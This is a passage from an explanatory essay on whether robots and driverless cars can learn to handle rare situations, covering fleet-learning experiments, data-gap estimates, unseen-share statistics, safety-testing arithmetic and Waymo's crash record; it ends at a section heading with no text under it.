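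People did a lot of the early teaching. The researchers started with π0, a general model from Physical Intelligence, and trained it on human demonstrations of each task. Operators then watched the robots and took over when they went wrong, and the researchers trained the policies on these corrections, which helped to raise average success from 36.3% to 81.0%. After that, nobody gave the robots any more demonstrations or corrections. They learned from their own attempts in a repeating cycle:

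1. The robots attempt the task. After each attempt, an operator labels it a success or a failure and puts the objects back in place.
2. Successful attempts from all the robots go into a shared store. The policy never imitates a failed attempt.
3. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searches the stored successes for stretches where a robot was in a similar position, allowing for the successful robot to have taken up to twice as long over the movement.
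4. The software typically keeps the ten closest matches and adds about a second of movement before and after each.
5. Training then draws on these stretches more often, and the improved policy goes back to all the robots.

The software controls the last step by giving every short segment of successful movement a weight. After each search, it multiplies the segment's weight by 0.88 and adds the fraction of the segment that each matching stretch covers. The chance that training uses a segment is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If robots keep failing to fit the charger into the box, for example, successful attempts at that step gain weight and the policy trains on them more often. The weights fall again when the failures stop.

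The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had not collected any of the training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before this stage | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| T-shirt folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packing | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

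Average success rose to 97.3%, and the average failure rate fell by 86%. The improvement in flower arranging was only one more successful attempt, but the others were large. Six people who did the same tasks by remote control had a success rate 16.7 percentage points lower on average. So when a robot fails at a task like these, an operator who takes over may do no better than the policy would on a second try. Operators are more likely to have an advantage in situations the policy has not practised.

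With a fleet of eight robots, the method made the policies for stool assembly and phone packing worse than before training. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data, and the amount of data may matter more than the number of robots.

The search for matching successes also mattered. On phone packing with 16 robots, the policy started with a 79.2% success rate. Training with the search raised the rate to 86.7%, while training on randomly chosen past successes lowered it to 64.2%, so collecting more successful attempts is not enough by itself.

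### What people still did

The robots needed no corrections during this stage, but running them took many people. One run with all 96 robots lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch. The robots completed 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute. Operators had to label each one as a success or failure, reset the objects and watch for danger. If labelling and resetting took one minute per attempt, this work alone would have occupied 24 people. Something also broke down about every 22 minutes, although breakdowns took up only 1.3% of the robots' time.

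Much of this work might disappear in commercial use. On a packing line, the next empty box would arrive by itself, and an inspection camera might detect whether the last one was complete. Doing without people would be harder in a home, where there may be no one to set up the scene for another try after a robot knocks over a vase.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about the long tail. The researchers tested the policies on the same tasks the policies had practised, using the same model of robot that had collected the data. The method also needs successes to copy, so if no robot in the fleet has ever got past a certain situation, the stored data won't help.

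The results still support part of the case against routine operators, because many requests for help come from failures at familiar tasks. Plus One's staff intervened on about one pick in 66, and presumably not all of those involved unusual parcels. If a fleet could remove most of these failures through practice, its operators would have much less to do, even if the robots handled surprises no better.

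### Chosen tasks and the rate of improvement

All these tests used tasks that somebody chose, but the long tail consists largely of situations that nobody thought to list. A policy could do well at all 16 Ember-0 tasks and still fail when a paper roll unwinds across a conveyor.

Supporters of general policies can reply that individual scores go out of date quickly, and that the rate of improvement is a better guide to what robots will soon be able to do. Some of the best figures for this argument are in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, which evaluates robot models. Playground combines many tests into an index based on the odds that a policy beats π0. The best policy's score rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous 12 months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed specifically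 for robots.

Playground also tracks the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. This share is easier to interpret than odds, which can rise ninefold without robots completing nine times as many tasks. On five benchmarks, it rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. On precision tasks, the best policy's odds rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress.

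Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, the best policy will within a year complete 90% of the most difficult tasks in a prominent test on real robots, taking minutes and costing about $12 for each. That is a high price for a few minutes' work, though AI prices have been falling fast. Three months is also a short period on which to base a one-year forecast, especially when Playground attributes the acceleration to just two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Song and colleagues found that robot learning had not yet shown a reliable scaling law, a regular relationship that lets engineers predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. They blamed the cost of collecting data with real robots and the limits of simulation. General-purpose language models may avoid part of this problem because they can learn much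 about the world without a robot.

The reply is therefore stronger for these models than for policies trained on the test tasks. When a model has had only five practice episodes, its score depends heavily on abilities it already had, and those should also help with tasks that nobody chose. This is a good reason to expect that robots will need fewer operators in future. But the best policy still succeeds less than 80% of the time on more than half of the tasks in Playground's five benchmarks, and a robot that fails one attempt in five needs someone to help it.

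## The case for narrower tasks and conventional engineering

A company can also make the robot's job easier instead of making the robot more capable. Engineers mount the arm in one place, light the work area evenly and deliver items in identical crates, so many odd situations never come up. They use ordinary software for the geometry and physics they already understand, and machine learning only for the parts they cannot work out in advance. A robot built this way needs much less training data and should need human help less often.

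Much of this case comes from two veteran roboticists. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting machines. Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot and now makes wheeled warehouse robots at Robust AI. Both have a commercial interest in the approach they recommend. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes investors asking why his company would bother when, in their view, everyone knows that humanoids will take over most jobs within two years.

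### How a parcel-sorting cell removes surprises

A sorting cell is an enclosed area where an arm picks parcels from a pile and drops each one into the right bin. Its designers deal with most kinds of variation before the arm starts working.

| What could vary | What the designers do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Place and lighting | Fix the arm, cameras and lamps in position | A dirty lens or a failing lamp |
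| People nearby | Put up barriers, and light beams that stop the arm if someone breaks them | An occasional stop |
| The task | Keep it to picking up a parcel and dropping it in a bin | Jobs that need a different machine |
| The grip | Use suction cups instead of fingers | Torn, floppy or porous surfaces |
| The parcels | Very little | Size, shape, weight and material |

Even the last row is slowly changing. Brooks points out that soft shipping materials and suction cups have evolved together, so suction cups now pick up soft packages more easily and quickly than any other gripper.

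A learned model handles much of the variation among parcels by choosing where to place the cup. Conventional software can then work out how to get the cup there. One of its methods is *inverse kinematics*, which calculates the joint angles that put the end of the arm at a chosen point. Suppose an arm that moves in a flat plane has an upper part 60 cm long and a forearm 40 cm long, and the parcel is 80 cm from the shoulder. If θ is how far the elbow bends from straight, then

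cos θ = (80² − 60² − 40²) / (2 × 60 × 40) = 0.25

and the elbow has to bend by about 76 degrees. The formula works for every point the arm can reach, including points it has never visited, and it needs no training data. Real arms have more joints and need more complicated mathematics, but the principle is the same. No formula this simple can predict how a half-full bag will sag when the arm lifts it, which is why the choice of grip is a better job for learning.

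In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) calls such methods "good old-fashioned engineering". He values them partly because engineers can test, repair and replace each module separately. If the arm misses a parcel, they can check whether the camera, the grasping model or the geometry caused the error.

Ambi's robots still drop a parcel a few times an hour. They have sorted more than 100 million parcels in 22 years of combined robot time, or about 520 an hour, so they probably drop fewer than one in 100. Goldberg calls the robots fully autonomous, but he says people help when a robot drops something.

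The design also means that failures do little harm. In an interview for A3's *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025), Goldberg said that warehouse staff often just collect the dropped boxes at the end of the day, and that a success rate above 90% was enough to make the machines worth buying. A robot with that success rate would be too unreliable to handle silicon wafers, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, or to bring hot soup to someone in bed.

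Robust AI has no remote operators. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that anyone in the warehouse can take hold of one of its robots and redirect it. The customer's staff therefore provide whatever help the robots need. This is convenient when staff already work alongside the robots, but it would not suit a robot working alone at night.

### The 100,000-year data gap

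Goldberg's best-known argument is an estimate of how far robots are behind language models in training data. The estimate, which he adapted from a comparison by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, has four steps.

1. Measure robot data by the hours that people have spent controlling robots while recording what they did.
2. Take the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of, Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours, and call this one year. (A year has 8,766 hours.)
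3. Measure a language model's data by how long a person would need to read it. For one of the largest models, Goldberg's figure is 1.2 billion hours. At 200 words a minute, that would be about 14 trillion words.
4. Divide 1.2 billion by 10,000. The language model has 120,000 times as much data, which Goldberg rounds to 100,000 years.

Goldberg turns this ratio into a waiting time by assuming that people keep collecting one year of robot data per year. The comparison also assumes that robots need as many hours of data as language models do, and that an hour of reading is as useful as an hour of robot control. He told A3 that the estimate is "somewhat naive" and that he doesn't expect the work to take 100,000 years. But he thinks robots may need more data than language models, because a robot has to choose movements for many joints at once instead of one next word.

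The assumption about how fast robots can collect data is the easiest to reject. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* each worked almost seven hours in a day, so a fleet of that size could record 10,000 hours in about 15 working days. However, those robots repeated a few tasks, and training a general-purpose policy requires more varied data.

Goldberg is sceptical about simulation and video, the two main substitutes for real robot data. Simulation works well for walking. Understanding AI describes how Figure trained a simulated humanoid over millions of attempts and then used the same model to make the real one walk. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape where the gripper touches the object. Goldberg says that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000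 years of video, but software struggles to recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images.

The roboticist Chris Paxton replied to an earlier version of the argument with his own calculation, in It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* He aimed for 2 trillion tokens, the small units of data that a model processes, which is about what Meta used to train its language model Llama 2. One robot producing ten useful tokens a second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years. Paxton raised this to 70,000 years to allow for idle time and repetitive data, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. He then assumed that ten years of simulation and ten years of human video would accompany each year of robot data. Dividing by ten once for each source gave him 0.7 years, at a cost of about a billion dollars.

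The last step is too generous. One year of robot data plus ten of simulation and ten of video makes 21 years of data, not 100, so the fleet would need a little over three years, which is still manageable. Paxton acknowledges that it would take longer if simulation and video teach contact between a gripper and an object poorly, which is the problem Goldberg emphasises.

The language models of late 2026 give more reason to doubt the estimate than Paxton's arithmetic does. GPT-6.2 Astra was not designed for robots, yet it succeeded in many of its attempts on XDOF's real robots. If a model can learn from text and images what a towel is and why someone might pull it, robots may need recordings mainly to learn how things feel and move when touched. The gap would then be much smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

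Some of Goldberg's forecasts for robot skills also look too cautious. He told UC Berkeley News that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb (the interview also appeared in The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025). Ten months later, Google DeepMind's humanoid could usually unscrew a bulb, but it failed in most attempts to screw one in.

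Goldberg's advice does not depend on the exact size of the data gap. He accepts that general learned policies will eventually beat hand-written models, and wants companies to use conventional engineering to get there. A company would build a robot that does one job well enough to sell, record data while it works, and then move on to a similar job. He expects robots to progress this way from warehouses to factories, then hospitals and finally homes. Ambi has used 1% of its sorting data to train a new model that picks more accurately than the last. Paxton doubts that this approach will produce general skills, since most deployed robots repeat one task in one place. Goldberg still held his view in January 2026, when *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discussed why robots would advance one application at a time.

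### Brooks on touch

Brooks thinks more data will not help if it is the wrong kind. In September 2025 he wrote that Figure and Tesla were training their humanoids on videos of people using their hands, which show how the fingers move but not how hard they press or when something starts to slip.

His main example is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long. She could still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles, but she kept failing to pick one up. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

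Brooks argues that the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which robot companies hope to repeat, depended on engineers' work as well as learning from raw data. Speech recognition, for instance, usually begins by splitting the sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts of a signal that listeners need. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks also suspects that a policy that maps each sensor reading to an action is the wrong thing to learn, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

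Several of Brooks's readers disagreed. One mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands. Another reader suggested that robots could make up for missing touch with other sensors, such as ultrasound. Brooks had no objection, and said he was criticizing training with ordinary cameras alone. This claim is much narrower than his title suggests, and it would not apply to a company that added good touch sensors. Such sensors are not ready, however. Newman reported in September 2026 that some companies had packed thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none could withstand heavy use.

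A third reader recalled that sceptics had once said the same about language models, claiming they couldn't master language without experience of the world. That is a good reason not to be too confident about what robots can't learn from cameras.

Results since then have given Brooks's argument mixed support. He had quoted his colleague Benjie Holson, who noted that folding towels requires only simple pinching and tolerates errors of one to three centimetres. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still called it one of the trickiest tasks for robots. But the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* learned to plug in a phone charger and succeeded almost every time, which takes much more precision than folding a towel. Apptronik's humanoid also did well at Mercedes-Benz, although nobody has shown that it could earn a profit there.

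Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeated his forecast that the dexterity of deployable humanoids would remain "pathetic" compared to human hands beyond 2036. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is far more optimistic. In Dwarkesh's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gave a median estimate of 2030 for robots that run a household by themselves. Brooks's date looks too late given the pace of progress in 2026, but robots could become useful in many jobs long before their hands match a person's.

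### The price of a tidy workplace

The drawback of conventional engineering is that it has to be redone for each new task. Goldberg says that a sorting machine involves many small decisions about suction cups, cameras, lighting and wiring. When Ambi expanded from sorting parcels to stacking them on pallets, it needed a different machine, which works like a crane beside a conveyor belt. It trained the new machine's software in simulation to pack parcels tightly. Ambi could reuse some of its earlier work, because its pictures of real parcels helped the new system estimate how to stack them.

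Homes are much harder to engineer. Goldberg gives the example of a half-eaten packet of crackers in a clear wrapper. Depth sensors often miss transparent material, and a robot that detects the wrapper may not recognise that it is empty and safe to squeeze. Brooks complains that humanoid companies film their home demonstrations on sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around.

At a debate in May 2025, Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, made the same point against hand-written models, saying that their assumptions collapse outside controlled environments, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, described a robot that learned to core and slice apples and, with more training data, began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, replied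 that without models, engineers risk building systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine models with learning from data, which is close to what Ambi already does. He gave examples in which robots trained only on raw data struggled with edge cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

Even when nobody can rearrange a robot's surroundings, a company can narrow its task. iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. A robot vacuum works in a messy room because it only has to clean the floor, and when it gets stuck under the sofa, it can stay there until its owner frees it.

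### Robotaxis and their limits

A robotaxi company can choose which streets its cars use and when. If it limits the area, it can map every lane and traffic light in advance, so the cars have less to work out as they drive. If it keeps the cars off the road in snow, they don't have to find lane lines hidden beneath it. Restricting the type of road also helps, because a car that can't handle a situation can stop more safely on a quiet street than on a freeway. Waymo withdrew from freeways twice in 2026, in May and November.

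Such limits can reduce requests for help by a larger percentage than they reduce trips. Suppose that 5% of a company's trips involve freeways or bad weather, and that these trips produce 30% of its requests for help. If the company refuses them, requests per remaining trip fall by about a quarter. Refusing them might still be a mistake if they are mostly airport trips, which passengers would pay well for.

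Expansion then means preparing one city after another. Brooks expected Waymo to grow from five major US cities to ten during 2026, and thought it could not reach 50 in 2027. By August, Waymo's cars were in 15 US cities. Even if some of these are too small to count as major, preparing new cities does not seem to be holding the company back much.

Limits on operating conditions help least with unexpected events that happen when cars are already on the road. On 4 July 2026, crowds drove to see the fireworks around the Golden Gate Bridge, and Brooks reports that Waymo's cars caused traffic jams lasting several hours across the north of San Francisco. Waymo could have closed the area to its cars that evening because the date of the fireworks was known in advance. It could not have done the same for the power cut the previous December, when its cars were already on the road and had to request human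 help with the dark traffic lights.

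## How much experience rare situations demand

No company can shield its robots from every surprise, so the software has to learn to handle some of them. Many supporters of learned policies expect it to do so as fleets grow, while Goldberg thinks robots still have far too little data. Who is right depends largely on how reliable a robot has to be and how many kinds of surprise it could meet.

### Failures per shift

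A success rate that sounds high can still leave many failures. A robot that attempts 60 tasks an hour attempts 480 in an eight-hour shift.

| Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|
| 96% | About 19 per shift |
| 99% | About 5 per shift |
| 99.9% | About one every two shifts |
| 99.997% | About one every 69 shifts |

Apptronik's humanoid achieved a 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz. At that rate, a robot attempting one task a minute would fail every 25 minutes on average. To raise the rate to 99.9%, engineers have to eliminate 39 of every 40 failures.

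The last row comes from the car industry. Russell Ong, head of product management at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew (2026) that many carmakers have learned that the bar is "closer to 99.997%" than to 99.9%. iMerit sells edge-case data, so it benefits when customers set high targets, but a car does need to be far more reliable than a machine that handles parcels.

Each improvement also makes the next one harder, because the robot produces fewer failures to learn from. At a 96% success rate, engineers get 19 failures a shift from a single robot. At 99.997%, a robot working one shift every weekday would take more than three months to fail once.

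### The chance of meeting something new

Some failures happen because the robot has never met that kind of situation before. Suppose that p is the probability that a task involves a particular kind of situation. The robot will have missed that kind in all of its first n tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next task is of a kind it has never seen is therefore, on average,

U(n) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

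where the sum covers every kind of situation. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, call this quantity the "missing mass". A plainer name is the unseen share.

The shape of the tail determines how fast the unseen share falls, as two made-up examples show. The first has a light tail, with 10,000 kinds of rare situation that each turn up once in a million tasks and together make up 1% of tasks. After a million tasks, the robot has met most of them, and the unseen share is about 0.37%. After five million, it is 0.007%.

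The second example has a heavy tail with an unlimited number of kinds of situation. The k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k², so the second is a quarter as frequent as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as frequent. The share of situations that are of kinds not yet seen falls roughly as one over the square root of experience, so halving it takes four times as much experience.

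The table applies both examples to a fleet of 100 robots that share what they learn, with each robot doing 480 tasks every day.

| Tasks so far | Time needed | Unseen share, light tail | Unseen share, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 weeks | 0.37% | 0.07% |
| 5 million | 3½ months | 0.007% | 0.03% |
| 10 million | 7 months | 0.00005% | 0.02% |
| 100 million | Almost 6 years | Practically zero | 0.007% |

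After seven months, the fleet with the light tail meets a new kind of situation about once every six or seven weeks. The fleet with the heavy tail still meets about ten new kinds a day, and after almost six years it meets three a day. Early results could mislead the company, because the fleet with the heavy tail looks safer for the first few weeks.

Both examples are only illustrations, and a real tail could be worse than either. If frequency fell in proportion to 1/k^1.25 instead of 1/k², halving the unseen share would take 32 times as much data.

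### Working out which tail a robot faces

A company can estimate the unseen share from its own records by dividing the number of kinds of situation that have occurred exactly once by the number of tasks. The statistician I. J. Good developed this method from an idea of Alan Turing's. It works because, if we pick a past task at random, its kind is missing from the rest of the records only if that kind occurred once. In the heavy-tail example, about 690 kinds would have occurred once after a million tasks, which gives the 0.07% in the table.

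The same count can show whether the tail is heavy or light. In the heavy-tail example, about half of the kinds seen so far will have occurred only once, no matter how long the robots work. In the light-tail example, the share of oddities seen so far that have occurred only once falls from 58% after a million tasks to 3% after five million. A company would therefore learn more from tracking this percentage over time than from adding up its robots' hours or miles.

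The method assumes that the mix of situations stays the same and that each task is independent of the last. Neither is quite true in a warehouse where packaging changes with the seasons and odd parcels arrive in batches.

The answer can also change completely depending on which situations are counted as the same kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied software that uses wearable motion sensors to recognise what people are doing. The public recordings they used covered 14 activities. When they also distinguished how the sensor was tilted and how vigorously the person was moving, there were 78 kinds, and more of the data fell into kinds with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into kinds with fewer than five examples.

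They found the same 95% in the records of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that the problem is general. But spreading 275 admissions over many specific diagnoses was almost certain to give that result. The 95% mainly reflects how finely they divided the data. A slightly tilted sensor may not make a situation any harder for the software.

Pal and colleagues also provide a simple formula that is more useful here. If B is the share of tasks for which the software has had too few examples, then

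overall success = (1 − B) × success on familiar tasks + B × success on the rest.

Suppose that B is 1%, meaning that 1% of tasks are unfamiliar, and that a robot succeeds at 99.95% of familiar tasks and 60% of unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate is 99.55%, but almost nine in ten of its failures come from the unfamiliar tasks.

The formula also shows how much a general-purpose policy could help. In the heavy-tail example, a policy that handled nine out of ten new kinds of situation on first encounter would prevent as many of these failures as 100 times more experience. In the light-tail example, the same ability would save the fleet only about 2.3 million tasks, or seven weeks of work. Broad ability therefore matters most when the tail is heavy, which is also when more data helps least.

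### Why testing takes so long

Even if a robot can handle rare situations, the company needs a lot of experience to prove it. If a robot fails with probability p on each task, it gets through n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. Medical researchers use this result, called the "rule of three", to judge side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states that if none of n patients has a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

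The robot that does 480 tasks a shift would therefore have to complete 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, or a little over six shifts of work, to show that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. To show a success rate of at least 99.997%, it would have to complete 100,000 in a row, which would take more than 200 shifts.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

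This is the minimum the company would have to drive. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths along the way. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far.

Fleets have grown considerably since then. A fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo reported in 2026, would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months but would need 42 years to cover 8.8 billion. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, so even a few million miles can be informative. But the calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, and a company that updates its software every few weeks has to decide whether miles driven on earlier versions still count as evidence.

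### Why fixing each failure may not be enough

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) asked what a company would gain from a billion miles of testing if it fixed every problem it found. He compared two hypothetical cases in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average.

Suppose a company tests its cars for a billion miles, and they meet a surprise once every million miles on average. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the cars meet each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the cars still meet about 1,000 surprises, but almost every one is of a different kind. After fixing those, the engineers have dealt with only about 1% of the kinds, and the average distance between surprises has risen from 1 million miles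 to 1.01 million.

Before testing, the two scenarios have the same number of surprises per mile. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a company might never make its cars acceptably safe just by driving them and fixing each failure. He thought the cars would also have to cope with novelty and detect surprises as they happen.

The example is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that fixing one kind of surprise doesn't help with any other. A car that learns to avoid a mattress will probably do better with a sofa too. If each of the 1,000 repairs covered 50 related kinds, the engineers could remove up to half of the surprises. Koopman accepted in 2018 that generalising from road data would help, and he put a question mark in the title of his slide on the heavy tail.

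Koopman has since become more certain. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He stresses that many are unusual combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a stop sign fixed in the ground, a car should stop and then go when the way is clear. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The car may not learn this difference even if its training data contains plenty of people, poles and stop signs.

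Koopman's argument is strong on this point, but his definition of an edge case makes his conclusion hard to test. He counts anything under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake by a car without faulty equipment is an edge case by definition. Edge cases would then persist as long as cars make mistakes. A better test is whether the harm from edge cases keeps falling as fleets grow, and Koopman agrees that what matters is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. He thinks reaching acceptable risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible.

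### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity alone makes dangerous events hard to learn from, even if there are only a few kinds. They do not think the shape of the tail is the main problem.

Rare dangers are hard to learn from because of how training works. At each step, the training program takes a batch of recorded moments, calculates how to change the numbers in the policy based on each one, and averages the results. Moments of uneventful driving contain almost no information about how to avoid a crash. If one moment in a million is dangerous, about 999 out of 1,000 batches of a thousand moments contain no dangerous moment, so the average is mostly noise.

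Liu and Feng prove a result about how large this noise is. Let ρ be the share of moments that are dangerous. If the uneventful moments cancel out on average, then under a further simplifying assumption

variance using all moments ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the dangerous ones.

If ρ is one in a million, training on every moment takes at least a million times as many moments as training only on the dangerous ones to learn equally precisely. The assumptions fit best early in training, so the exact factor may not hold later. The problem also gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

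The result suggests picking out the dangerous moments and training on those, but they are hard to recognise. In the 2022 preprint of *Curse of rarity*, Liu and Feng warned that recordings of crashes are not enough, because the software also needs near misses in which the car avoided a crash. Otherwise, the training data shows the penalty for a bad choice but includes no examples of a good one.

They also suggest improving the software's ability to generalise and reason. They point out that a person learns to drive in less than 100 hours, so huge amounts of driving data cannot be the only way to learn. Third, they suggest making dangerous events less frequent, for instance by combining learned software with conventional methods that rule out unsafe actions, or by adding roadside sensors. Rarity is therefore a reason to doubt that ordinary driving will teach a car everything, but it does not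 prove that a car can't learn.

### Searching for trouble in simulation

Instead of waiting for dangerous events to happen by chance, engineers can use a simulator in which other drivers run red lights or cut in far more often than real people do. This makes the simulated crash rate much too high, so they correct it with a method called importance sampling. If real drivers run a certain red light once in 100,000 crossings and simulated drivers run it once in 100, the engineers see the event 1,000 times as often, so they count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash.

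Rare-event simulation has been practical for some years. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and Sinha used a version of it on a simulated highway and measured crash risk 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary random simulation.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much larger test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source system for driverless cars. The researchers built a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts. In ordinary simulated traffic, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers then made the surrounding drivers more dangerous and sent the car on about 3,500 laps.

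After correcting for the extra danger, the researchers estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The laps also exposed faults they had not been looking for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers who ignored its right of way. At one junction, it stopped on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going.

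These results answer part of Koopman's objection that simulation only tests what engineers have thought of. The simulator could produce the exact arrangement of cars at the roundabout without anyone having thought of it, because it was a new combination of familiar things. But a simulator will not produce a mattress or a man in a dinosaur costume unless someone adds one.

The test also left out perception. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so it could not mistake a plastic bag for a rock, and they acknowledge that simulating sensors and human behaviour realistically remains difficult. Autoware's crash rate was also easier to measure because it crashed often. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 32,000 miles of ordinary driving for a car that crashes every 330 miles, but 32 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The method could therefore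 save the most testing on safer cars.

Testing on a real track is slower still. The researchers put a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving software through ten staged encounters with a dummy car or a dummy child, and it passed all ten. They meant only to show that such tests are feasible. Ten passes are limited evidence of reliability, since a car that fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all.

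### Waymo's record

Waymo has the best evidence that a company can make driverless cars safe without first encountering every rare situation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
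| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Luck does not explain differences this large. Even if Waymo was lucky to have only three serious crashes, the true reduction is very probably at least 85%. The comparison adjusts for where in each city the cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It covers only ordinary streets, not freeways, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to make a separate claim about deaths.

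An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. They had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but those figures run to 2026 and exclude minor collisions, so both results could be correct.

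Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also pointed out in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Its crash record therefore comes partly from versions no longer in use, which makes it a less precise guide to today's cars. Most of the miles are fairly recent, though, because the fleet has grown so quickly.

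Waymo argues that its cars' crash rate would not be so low if they couldn't handle many difficult situations. The cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. The argument is convincing for dangers that come up often. Almost half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, which cars pass through constantly. A driver that is never drunk or looking at a phone can prevent many crashes there without knowing how to handle a rare situation such as a film crew.

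The crash record is less informative about the rarest situations. A car that can't interpret a scene can often slow down, stop and request help from an operator, and none of that counts as a crash. The figures therefore measure the safety of cars and operators working together. They show that rare situations need not make the service dangerous, but they don't show how often cars need help, since a company could have the same crash record with ten times as many requests.

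### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

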